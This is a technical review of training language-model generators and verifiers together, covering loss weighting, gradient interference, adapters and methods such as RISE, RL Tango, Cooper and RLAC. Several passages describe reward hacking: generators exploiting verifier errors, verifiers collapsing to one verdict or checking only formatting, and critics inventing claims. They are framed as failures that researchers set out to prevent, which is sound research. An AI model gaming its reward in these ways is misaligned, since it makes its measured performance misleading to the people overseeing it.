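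*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a better baseline, storing more past experience, regularising the actor and normalising the rewards differently. The unweighted sum of the losses then performed about as well as PCGrad on ten tasks, and on 50 tasks PCGrad's small lead was not significant. Results on three image benchmarks were similar. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad, which needs a separate gradient for every task. With only two roles, generator and verifier, the extra time would be far smaller.

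Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the weights of the losses at every step. In the two-vector example,

$$3\,(1,0)+1.4\,(-2,1)=(0.2,1.4),$$

so its update points in the same direction as a weighted sum with $\lambda=1.4/3\approx0.47$, inside the window of 0.4 to 0.5. What PCGrad offers is an automatic choice of weight that can follow the gradients as they change.

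In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that adapting the weights during training brought no benefit. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once and varied the share of training examples from each language, which has the same effect as weighting the losses. For English into French and Chinese, this simple sweep traced a curve of the best available trade-offs. PCGrad and four other specialised methods matched trade-offs on this curve but never improved on them. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned barely changed during training.

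Xin and colleagues also replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only about 600,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. A fixed split of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best results on both languages, while the specialised methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on test data. Computing a gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5, and using the same extra compute for a larger model improved results on both languages.

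Poor tuning probably explains some of the earlier gains. Xin and colleagues found that searching only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. A new method can appear better by that margin if the learning rates tried for the competing method happened to be poor.

In response to earlier work, Gama and Grassi (2025, *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*) tested 16 ways of combining losses on harder combinations of tasks, such as recognising one digit in an image while reconstructing another. Most of the specialised methods, mainly the recent ones, clearly beat equal weights. On street scenes, the advantage appeared only after they added a third task, and grew when they increased the number of object classes from 7 to 19. When two tasks were very similar, the specialised methods gave them nearly equal weights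 and gained nothing.

This reply supports the family of methods more than PCGrad itself, which did not make Gama and Grassi's shortlist of eight for further testing. They also agree that well-chosen fixed weights remain competitive. Their main practical objection to fixed weights is that nobody can predict the right ones in advance, and searching for them becomes impractical with many tasks. The search is easier for a model with two roles, which has only one ratio to tune.

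Other work suggests ways to shorten that search. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) found that weights that perform well tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, and they use this to choose weights without a compute-intensive search. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights stayed fairly consistent across network depths and widths, so a developer might tune them on a small model first. Both results come from conventional multi-task benchmarks, and neither involves a model judging its own solutions.

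If all the losses are convex, fixed weights can reach any optimal trade-off, and no other algorithm can do better. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad on theoretical grounds, because the method has no clear objective at each step and its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. The two-task limit matters less here because there are only two roles, generator and verifier.

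A tuned loss weight is the sensible baseline for a jointly trained generator and verifier, and a comparison without it provides little evidence about projection. However, the translation and vision tests used fixed data, whereas the verifier's examples change as the generator learns. The best weight may therefore change during a run, and an adaptive method would be most likely to beat a tuned weight in that case.

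### What the measured cosines show

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no measurement of the cosine similarity between generation and verification gradients in a language model, so it is unclear whether the two usually conflict, align or are nearly orthogonal. The closest measurements are for other pairs of objectives.

*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients from reasoning tokens and tool-use tokens in a model that alternates between reasoning and calling a search tool. In 16 sampled outputs from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the two kinds of gradient were nearly at right angles. Gradients of the same kind from different outputs had small angles between them, so noise does not explain the result.

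Li, Yi and colleagues conclude that joint training forces a compromise that is worse for both skills. However, orthogonal gradients do not harm each other by the first-order test, though they do dilute each other's steps. Any direct harm must come from curvature or build up over many updates.

Their other evidence for conflict needs a similar caution. They trained versions of the model on reasoning tokens only, on tool-use tokens only and on both, and compared the log-odds $z$ of a correct answer to each question. The system of equations they solve reduces to an interaction of

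$$\lambda_{\text{interaction}}=z_{\text{both}}-z_{\text{tool}}-z_{\text{reasoning}}+z_{\text{base}},$$

which was negative for most questions. But a negative value can also mean that the two kinds of training solve the same questions. If accuracy is 20% for the base model, 60% after either kind of training and 80% after both, the interaction is −0.81, even though training on both gave the best model. In the experiment, the negative values were concentrated on questions that either skill alone could already solve, as one would expect from such overlap.

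*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines gradient interference within verification. It trains code models to label programs as buggy or correct, and compares the average gradients for the two classes. Their squared cosine was 0.91 to 0.95, so the gradients lie almost along one line. Squaring removes the sign, but a training run showed that the gradients point in opposite directions. When one model trained only on buggy programs, it caught 100% of them within 20 steps, but the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to 0% over 30 steps.

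An update that teaches this model to say "buggy" about buggy programs evidently makes it say so about correct ones too, so catching bugs and accepting correct programs are almost directly opposed. By the formula for the window of weights, both could improve in the same step only if the developer set the balance between the two classes to within about 5% to 10%. With the full training set, the model failed in the opposite way, catching none of the buggy programs by step 30. The run on buggy programs alone used a single random seed, and a stronger model might separate the classes better. Still, it shows that severe interference can occur within the verifier's own task, before any conflict with solving.

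*Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that supervised learning and GRPO had a "conflict ratio" close to 0.5 throughout joint training, and describes the conflict as persistent. If the ratio is the share of weights that the two gradients push in opposite directions, two unrelated gradients would also have a ratio of about 0.5.

A convincing measurement of interference between generation and verification would compute the two gradients separately on many batches and compare them with a same-role baseline. It would also repeat this at several stages of training, since the cosine between the gradients at the start is a poor predictor of the cosine a thousand steps later.

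### Separate adapters on a shared base

Interference requires both roles to update the same weights, and a developer can prevent that without storing two complete models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. Li, Yi and colleagues give each kind of token its own correction, so that a layer with input $h$ computes

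$$h'=Wh+B_uA_uh,\qquad u\in\{\text{reasoning},\text{tool use}\}.$$

Special tokens that mark the start of a tool call determine which adapter is active. Each adapter receives gradients only from its own tokens. Across all the trainable weights, the two gradients are $(g_1,0)$ and $(0,g_2)$, so their dot product is zero. The base weights $W$ have to stay frozen, because otherwise both gradients would include terms for $W$ and could conflict there.

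The method, called DART, was tested on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All weights shared (Search-R1) | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| Several adapters, mixed for each token (MixLoRA) | 36.2% | 32.5% |
| One adapter per skill (DART) | 39.9% | 40.5% |

For the base model, most of the gain came on questions that require several documents, where the average rose from 17.1% to 32.4%. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, because a single adapter with the same total rank did about as well as full sharing. DART also performed nearly as well as two entirely separate models. These results are better evidence than the measured angles between gradients that sharing hurt performance, and they show that isolation can help even when gradients do not point in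 opposite directions.

*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) applies the same design to a generator and a verifier. It trains them on tax calculations with separate low-rank adapters, using Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves the generator unchanged. Its generators are diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing it from left to right. The verifier, DiVR, consists of an adapter and a small output layer on the generator's frozen weights, about 1% of the size of the base model. It learns from the generator's own samples, labelled by whether the final answer was right, to predict whether a partly written solution will succeed. When DiVR gives a block of text a low score, the generator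 writes four alternatives, and the method keeps the highest-scoring version.

With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, DiVR raised average accuracy on five mathematics and coding benchmarks from 35.3% to 43.4%, using 1.9 to 3.5 times the compute of ordinary decoding. A test on Sudoku suggests that such a small addition is enough because the frozen model already contains much of the information needed for judging. A linear classifier applied to the generator's internal states distinguished wrong cells from right ones with an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's own confidence.

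Training DiVR leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it can neither harm nor improve the generator, and the whole gain comes from choosing among outputs. Freezing the base also prevents generator training from changing the verifier through shared weights. A verifier adapter could still become outdated if the generator kept learning in its own adapter, and the generator could still exploit the verifier's scores if they became the reward.

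Adapters also complicate scheduling, as Li, Yi and colleagues acknowledge, because a system that serves many users at once has to switch adapters in the middle of an output. A verifier that judges only finished solutions needs only one switch per solution.

Using two complete models removes the shared base as well. This takes more memory and prevents each role from learning from the other's gradient, which is a loss when the dot product of the two gradients is positive. *Escaping the Verifier* began with separate models for the policy and critic, then moved both roles into one model to save memory. In its ablations, the shared model performed better.

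## Whether learning to verify helps or harms problem solving

Verification training could plausibly improve or harm problem solving. Solving a problem involves checking one's own steps, so a model that learns to find errors in finished solutions should make fewer errors itself. But gradient interference could cancel or outweigh that gain. In published experiments, adding verification training has changed solving accuracy by −1.7 to +8.7 points.

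### An experiment that would settle it

Let $S(n,m)$ be a model's solving accuracy after training on $n$ solutions and $m$ judgements per problem, with outside labels for both. A developer who can afford eight samples per problem can spend them all on solutions or split them evenly. The difference has two parts:

$$S(4,4)-S(8,0)=\underbrace{S(4,4)-S(4,0)}_{\text{effect of learning to judge}}+\underbrace{S(4,0)-S(8,0)}_{\text{effect of fewer solutions}}.$$

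If the split run does worse, learning to judge may still have helped, but not enough to make up for training on fewer solutions. Separating the two effects requires a run with four solutions and no judgements. A fair test would also use several random seeds and tune the weight on verification.

It would also have to count compute carefully. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FABSVer* that with $k$ solutions to each of $N$ problems and $m$ judgements of each solution, the model must generate $Nk(1+m)$ outputs instead of $Nk$. Even one judgement per solution doubles the number. In their method, the model writes the solution and the verdict in a single output, and training took 51% to 71% as long as with existing methods.

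### Verifying what a model cannot generate

Transfer from judging to solving is not automatic. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study verifiers that score a solution by how much more likely training has made it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. If training raises a correct solution's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion and raises no wrong solution's probability, the model ranks the correct one first but will almost never write it. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can score every correct solution above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ even if its total probability of writing a correct solution grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

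One test of whether learning to verify affects problem solving used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 ten-vertex graphs to prefer a valid route to an invalid one. On 200 new graphs, it ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. It then tried to write a route once for each of the 1,200 graphs and never produced a valid one. A random ordering of ten vertices follows a given cycle only about once in 181,000 tries, so even a model a hundred times better than chance could easily have failed on every graph. The test therefore shows that the model was a poor solver, but not that its solving ability stayed the same.

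Checking a route only requires looking up ten edges, which is little help in finding a route. Checking a mathematical solution often means redoing part of the calculation, so there is more reason to expect that learning to check solutions helps a model produce them.

### Training on verification alone

Chen and colleagues tested this directly in February 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, rewarding either correct solutions or correct judgements. A program that compared answers with the reference supplied the labels in both cases. Each step of verification training went as follows:

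1. The current model wrote eight solutions to each problem in the batch, and the program labelled them.
2. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong solutions, along with every problem that the model had failed in all eight attempts.
3. From the rest they selected solutions to many different problems, half of them correct and half wrong.
4. The model judged these solutions, and GRPO rewarded the verdicts that matched the labels.

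Without balanced labels, a model could earn a high reward by giving every solution the same verdict, because most solutions are wrong early in training and most are right later.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. It also gives accuracy at judging another model's solutions, with the change from before training in brackets.

| Model | Trained on | Solving | Tokens per answer | Judging |
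|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% (+0.4) |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% (−4.6) |
| 3B | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% (+5.9) |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% (+4.4) |
| 7B | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% (+5.0) |

Models trained only to judge solutions ended up about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill transfers only from judging to solving. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but in the 7B model, training on solving improved judging almost as much as training on judging did.

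A further test suggests that learning to judge solutions helps models solve problems by making them better at recovering from mistakes. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partly written solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models finish them. The model trained on judging recovered significantly more often than the untrained one, while training on solving made only a marginal difference.

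Training on solving may have achieved little on some benchmarks, which would make the comparison less impressive. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the 7B model scored 70.9% after training on solving and 74.7% after training on judging. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, measured 73.8% for the same model with no further training. The two groups used different sampling settings, so this is only a rough check. On the AMC23 competition problems, both kinds of training appear to have helped. Liu and colleagues measured 50.6% before either kind of training, and the model scored 65.3% after training on solving and 59.7% after training on judging.

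Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better self-checking, which lets the model avoid redundant steps. But the difference may instead arise because training on solving made answers longer. The solving-trained 7B model averaged 7,053 tokens per answer on the AIME24 competition. Its training limit was 10,240 tokens, which may have cut off some of its attempts.

### Mixed, staged and alternating schedules

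Chen and colleagues then combined the two objectives in three ways. Mixed training optimises both in every step, following *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The staged schedule trains on judging for 400 steps and then on solving for 600. The alternating schedule interrupts solving at regular intervals for a phase of judging the solutions that the model has just written.

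| Schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Mixed | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Staged | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating training did best at 1.5B and 7B. At 3B it came within 0.1 points of training on judging alone. Mixed training helped slightly at 1.5B, made no difference at 3B and lowered the score by 1.7 points at 7B, which looks like interference that grows with model size.

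The loss at 7B depends on how one averages the benchmarks. Mixed training lost 8.3 points on AIME25 (30 problems) and 6.1 on AMC23 (40 problems), but gained 2.7 on OlympiadBench (about 675 problems) and 2.6 on MATH500 (500 problems). The published average gives each benchmark equal weight. If every problem counts equally instead, mixed training is about 1.6 points ahead of training on solving alone, and alternating training is about 1.4 ahead.

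Neither average is the correct one, since the small benchmarks contain harder problems and mixed training could harm performance on those in particular. But mixed training lowered the AIME24 score by only 0.5 points, and AIME24 is about as hard as AIME25. Chen and colleagues give no error estimates for these runs, so the drop at 7B is weak evidence of harm.

### V1-PairRL at a fixed budget

Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 24,000 programming problems for 150 steps, using eight samples per problem for both the baseline and V1-PairRL. The baseline used all eight to write programs, while V1-PairRL used four to write programs and four to judge pairs of them, and updated the model's weights using both roles together.

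V1-PairRL solved more problems than the baseline, even though it had half as many programs to learn from. The share of problems it solved with a single program was 2.9 percentage points higher on LiveCodeBench v5 (279 problems), 2.7 higher on LiveCodeBench v6 (131 problems) and 8.7 higher on CodeContests (165 problems). The gain on v6 amounts to three or four problems, and the gain on CodeContests to about 14.

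In the notation above, $S(4,4)$ was higher than $S(8,0)$. Singh and colleagues also report that training the baseline for longer with fewer samples did not improve it. If $S(4,0)$ is no better than $S(8,0)$, then learning to judge raised the score by at least $S(4,4) - S(8,0)$.

Some of that gain may reflect answer length rather than programming skill. Training made all the models' answers longer, and the baseline's often reached the token limit. Singh and colleagues reduced the problem by stopping the model's reasoning at the limit and giving it 2,000 more tokens to write its program, but a model that had to stop early could still lose accuracy. Equal numbers of samples also do not guarantee equal compute, because each judging prompt contains two programs.

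Under otherwise identical settings, a version that judged one program at a time scored about 6 points lower on CodeContests than V1-PairRL, but still roughly 3 points above the baseline. Judging programs individually may be less useful training because the scores bunch together. On one problem, an untrained model gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score, although only four were correct. A model comparing two programs can look for the difference between them.

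Singh and colleagues also compared judging current programs with judging programs that the untrained model had written in advance. Judging current programs gave better results on all three benchmarks. But the researchers measured this after the model had chosen among several of its own programs, so the advantage could come entirely from better selection.

### RISE

RISE, the method of Liu and colleagues, separates these two effects. The model solves a batch of 1,024 problems, with eight attempts at each, and then judges solutions to 128 of those problems by predicting their scores. A solution scores 1 if it is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if the answer is not in the required format. Proximal Policy Optimization then updates the weights on both sets of outputs in the same step.

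Training adds judgements to the usual number of solutions, so comparing it with ordinary training shows the effect of extra judging when the amount of solving data stays the same. The models are base versions of Qwen2.5, without instruction training.

| Model | Solving, ordinary training | Solving, RISE | Judging, ordinary training | Judging, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
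| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The apparent benefit to solving is small and comes largely from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. At 3B, RISE gained 5.0 points on AMC23 and only 0.1 in total across the other four benchmarks. At 7B, AMC23 accounts for about four fifths of the gain. AMC23 also contributed to the apparent harm in the mixed runs of Chen and colleagues.

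The judging scores should also be compared with what each model would have scored by rejecting every solution. Each model judged its own solutions, and most of the 1.5B model's were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 75.6%, slightly more than the model did. It did learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones on MATH500, where it scored 75.9% and rejecting everything would have scored about 45%. The 7B model averaged 69.2%, well above the 57% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

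Liu and colleagues varied the number of judging prompts from zero to the number of solving prompts. As that number grew, solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again, while judging kept improving. If the two roles had strongly conflicting gradients, solving accuracy should have fallen more steadily.

They also tried using judging data from the final checkpoint of an ordinary run. Judging accuracy was substantially lower than with current solutions, but solving accuracy was about the same. Current solutions therefore seem to matter mainly for the verifier's accuracy. This supports the view that better selection explains much of the advantage Singh and colleagues found for current programs.

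Explicit self-checks account for little of RISE's benefit. Words such as "verify" and "recheck" appeared in 6.5% of the 7B model's answers, up from 5.5%, and accuracy on answers containing them rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. A 6.5-point improvement on 6.5% of answers raises overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The model may also check its work without using these words.

### URPO

In *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model learns from three kinds of data: mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, sets of responses that people or other models have ranked, and open-ended instructions. The model scores each ranked response, and its reward is the number of pairs it puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a reward of $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

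For open-ended instructions, the model's own scores are the reward. Lu and colleagues leave these instructions out of the first 100 steps to make the scores more reliable. The baseline instead uses a separate, frozen reward model for open-ended instructions.

Starting from the 7B Qwen2.5 base model, URPO averaged 35.7% on mathematics, compared with 32.7% for the baseline. It scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 42.2. On a Llama-based model, URPO was one point ahead in mathematics. On Qwen3-8B, it was 0.2 points behind in mathematics but 2.5 ahead on AlpacaEval.

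In these comparisons, only URPO shares weights between the roles, keeps updating the judge and trains the solver on ranked responses, so its advantage could come from any of these. A run without ranked responses would show whether judging improved mathematics performance. Lu and colleagues did such a run but report only its judging score, 62.4 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the separate reward model.

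Their other ablations suggest that more training on judging does little harm. Average accuracy in mathematics was 35.7%, 34.9% and 35.8% when ranked responses, reasoning problems and instructions were mixed in ratios of 1:1:1, 2:1:1 and 3:1:1, respectively. Without reasoning problems it was 28.6%, still above the base model's 24.7%. Some of that rise probably came from learning to present answers properly, which almost any training can teach a base model.

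Lu and colleagues also report that URPO became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench. That score comes from a run without open-ended instructions, which reached only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval score of 44.8 comes from a different model, so these results do not show that one model became best at both roles.

### What explains the disagreement

Model size is a poor explanation for these conflicting results. Mixed training appeared to harm Chen and colleagues' 7B model, but RISE, which also updates both roles in the same step, had its largest gain at 7B. Both groups used Qwen2.5 and mathematics problems, but they differed in the starting version of the model, the reinforcement learning method, the training problems and probably the share of judging data. Any of these differences could matter more than size. No model in these experiments had more than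 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the effect scales.

The form of the judging task is a better supported explanation, because Singh and colleagues changed only that and saw a difference of about 6 points on CodeContests. But this evidence comes from one model and one kind of task. The form of the task also can't explain why results differ among the mathematics experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, because the models in both sets of experiments judged one solution at a time. It is also unclear whether programming benefits more than mathematics, since the only programming experiment is also the only one that had the model judge solutions in pairs.

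Learning a more demanding judging task might help problem solving more than learning to give a bare verdict. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a verifier to write the kind of feedback the same model produces when its prompt includes the reference solution. Such feedback locates the error, which is closer to solving the problem than answering "yes" or "no" is.

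The training schedule made the largest difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Alternating between solving and verifying beat mixing them by 3.1 points at 7B. That gap disappears when every problem is weighted equally, but a gap of about 3 points remains at 3B. RISE and V1-PairRL both mix the two roles within each update and still improve solving, so mixing does not always harm it.

Tuning could account for much of the remaining difference between schedules. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for every schedule, which treats them equally but may suit some better than others. *From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an adjustable weight on verification in its loss, and a comparison of mixed and alternating training should tune that weight first. On present evidence, verification training at these model sizes usually leaves solving unchanged or slightly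 better. The large gain on CodeContests is the exception that most needs replication.

### Why a lower score does not prove gradient conflict

If the mixed run at 7B really was worse, gradient conflict is one possible cause. The simplest alternative is that judgements took training weight away from solutions. If the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a batch and half of them belong to judgements, each solution has half its usual weight. Solving then improves more slowly even if the two gradients are orthogonal. Unbalanced labels, a poorly chosen learning rate or answers that reach the token limit could also lower the score.

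The success of alternating training does not prove conflict either. If a cycle has $a$ small steps on solving followed by $b$ on judging, it moves the weights by approximately

$$\eta\,(a\,g_s+b\,g_v),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_s$ and $g_v$ are the gradients for solving and judging. A mixed update with a weight of $b/a$ on judging moves them in the same direction. To first order, any conflict is the same under both schedules.

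Alternating and mixed training differ when the steps are large, or when the optimiser rescales them, as Adam does. If the judging gradient is a tenth as long as the solving gradient, it barely affects a mixed update. When judging has its own phase, Adam enlarges the judging steps to nearly full size once its running averages have adjusted. Alternating may therefore do better because it gives judging more weight. This would fit the results at 1.5B and 3B, where training on judging alone beat mixed training.

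Measuring the gradients during the run would test for conflict directly. Another option is to repeat the mixed run with separate adapters on a frozen base, which rule out interference, and compare it with an adapter trained on the same solutions but no judgements. If the mixed run at 7B still did worse, something other than interference would have to be the cause.

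## Training separate generator and verifier models together

If the generator and the verifier have separate weights, their gradients cannot interfere, and updating the generator cannot change the verifier. However, the generator can still exploit the verifier's errors between verifier updates, and the verifier still becomes stale if its training doesn't keep up with the generator's. The verifier can also learn a bad standard from bad labels.

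Bad labels can bring back always-yes collapse. In *Sci-CoE* (2026), a method for training on scientific questions, the verifier writes checks for a solver's answers. If the verifier were rewarded whenever an answer passed its check, it could earn almost the maximum by checking only the answer's layout, since nearly every answer would pass. The verifier would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the solver would receive plenty of reward but learn nothing from it. This is an argument for adding another reward, not an experimental result, but it applies whether or not the two roles share weights.

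### The moving-target problem

When the two models train together, the generator learns from the current verifier's verdicts, and the verifier learns from the current generator's solutions. An update that suits the other model's current version can therefore be wrong once that model changes.

*DARC* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that writes questions and a model that answers them. Suppose, for example, that the question writer gets the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time. If its questions are slightly too hard, its gradient points towards easier ones. But if the solver meanwhile improves enough that the same questions become too easy, making them even easier lowers the question writer's next reward. The researchers also compared models from different rounds of such training and found that accuracy did not rise steadily.

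Training can also go in circles. Let $x$ be how much more often than at equilibrium the generator uses some trick, and $y$ how much harder than at equilibrium the verifier looks for it. The trick pays less when $y$ is high, and looking for it pays more when $x$ is high. The simplest model of this is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x.$$

The generator uses a trick, the verifier learns to catch it, the generator drops it, the verifier stops checking for it, and the trick returns. With continuous updates, the models' squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, stays constant. If they instead take simultaneous steps of size $\eta$, each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$ and they spiral outwards. With $\eta=0.1$, their distance from equilibrium grows by 64% in 100 steps.

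*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists cycling as one of three instabilities in adversarial training, along with divergence and mode collapse (a shrinking range of outputs). It attributes cycling to losses that are non-convex in the networks' weights. Non-convexity can't be the whole explanation, because the model above is linear in each player's choice and still cycles. Adding a pull of strength $\lambda$ towards equilibrium, so that $dx/dt=-y-\lambda x$ and $dy/dt=x-\lambda y$, makes the distance from equilibrium shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The paper's method includes a KL term that gives its game a single equilibrium.

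Outside labels change the incentives of the generator and verifier. In the cycling model, one player's gain is the other's loss. A verifier rewarded for agreeing with reference answers gains nothing when the generator fails, and both do well if the generator writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. RL Tango and Cooper work this way. RLAC rewards its critic for finding flaws in the generator's work, so it is closer to the cycling model.

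One model can also become too strong for the other. If the verifier rejects everything, or the generator fools it every time, the verdicts within each group are all the same and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) restarts the models from their base weights in every round. This keeps one round's mistakes from carrying over in the weights, but the models have to relearn whatever was useful.

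### A round of RL Tango

*RL Tango* starts its generator from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps. Each round then consists of three generator updates and one verifier update:

1. The generator writes five solutions to each problem in a batch, and a program compares the final answers with the reference answers.
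2. The verifier judges every step of every solution. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step earns $1/K$ if the verifier calls it correct and $-1/K$ if not.
3. The generator trains on a weighted sum of two advantages, $(1-\alpha)A^{\text{answer}}+\alpha A^{\text{step}}$. With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001 to reduce the risk of hacking.
4. After three such updates, the generator writes one solution to each problem in a new batch and the verifier judges it five times. A judgement earns a reward if its overall verdict agrees with the program, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting.

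The outside labels cover only the overall verdict, but the generator's reward from the verifier depends on the verifier's judgements of individual steps, which have no labels. A verifier can therefore earn full reward for a correct verdict even when its judgements of the steps are wrong.

In an example from the paper, the problem is to find the whole numbers $n$ for which a formula containing $\log n$ gives a real number. The solution has a sign error in the range where $\log n$ lies between 0 and 1. The verifier marks that step incorrect, but its stated reason is that a whole number $n$ can't lie between 0 and 1, which confuses $n$ with its logarithm. The mark on the step and the final verdict are both right, so nothing in training would correct the reasoning.

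Judgement of steps nevertheless improved. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with annotated errors, the trained verifier had an average F1 score of 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (F1 here combines accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions.)

In early versions, the verifier collapsed to calling every solution incorrect, which was usually right because the generator was still failing most problems. The fix weights each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the size of its class (correct or incorrect), so solutions in the rarer class count more. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, so the wrong ones outweigh the correct ones by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Like Soft-SVeRL's safeguards, this weighting can prevent a collapse but can't undo a complete one.

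After 200 generator updates, RL Tango averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer check alone. The gain was about 7 points even on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, the two largest benchmarks. $\alpha$ never exceeded 0.1, so the answer check supplied most of the generator's reward throughout.

### A round of Cooper

In Cooper, a method by Hong and colleagues, the generator's whole reward comes from a learned verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that reads the problem, the reference answer and the solution. In each training step, the generator writes 16 solutions per problem, the classifier scores them, and GRPO updates the generator. The classifier then trains on one pair of solutions per problem.

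The better solution in the pair is one of the generator's own that a rule-based program has marked correct. For the worse one, an assistant model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new answer doesn't match. If $R$ is the classifier's score, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{correct})-R(\text{wrong})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the gap between the scores grows.

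The method relies on the rule-based program being more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. On a benchmark of labelled solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct (96%), so its acceptances are good labels for the better half of a pair. But 204 of the 738 it rejected were also correct, which means it found only 63% of the correct solutions, because it often failed to recognise an answer in an unusual format. These mistaken rejections matter less for the worse half because the assistant was told to produce a wrong answer.

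Another limitation is that the constructed errors are careful solutions with wrong answers, which may be quite unlike the hacks a generator discovers. If the generator learned to write an empty phrase that the classifier accepts, no pair would contain that phrase as a wrong example.

### A round of RLAC

RLAC, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, is for tasks where an output can fail in too many ways to check them all. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the observation that an output passes every check if and only if it passes the one it is most likely to fail. If $R(s,a,c)$ is 1 when output $a$ to prompt $s$ passes check $c$, then

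$$\prod_{c}R(s,a,c)=\min_{c}R(s,a,c).$$

A critic therefore tries to name the check most likely to fail, and an outside validator carries out only that one. A round on short biographies goes as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of a person.
2. For each biography, the critic names a sentence and a claim in it that is probably false.
3. The validator confirms that the sentence really contains the claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
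4. The generator trains to prefer biographies that survived over biographies that failed. The critic proposes four claims per biography and trains to prefer those that turned out to be real errors.

Checking whether the sentence contains the claim stops the critic from earning rewards by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the generator. Both models train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better output in a pair relative to the worse one.

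For programs, the critic proposes a test input, and the validator runs it on both the generated program and a reference program and compares the results. One task was to resize a drawing while keeping its contents, and the generated program returned a blank canvas of the new size. Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty drawing, for which a blank canvas is the correct result. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled square, which can reveal the mistake.

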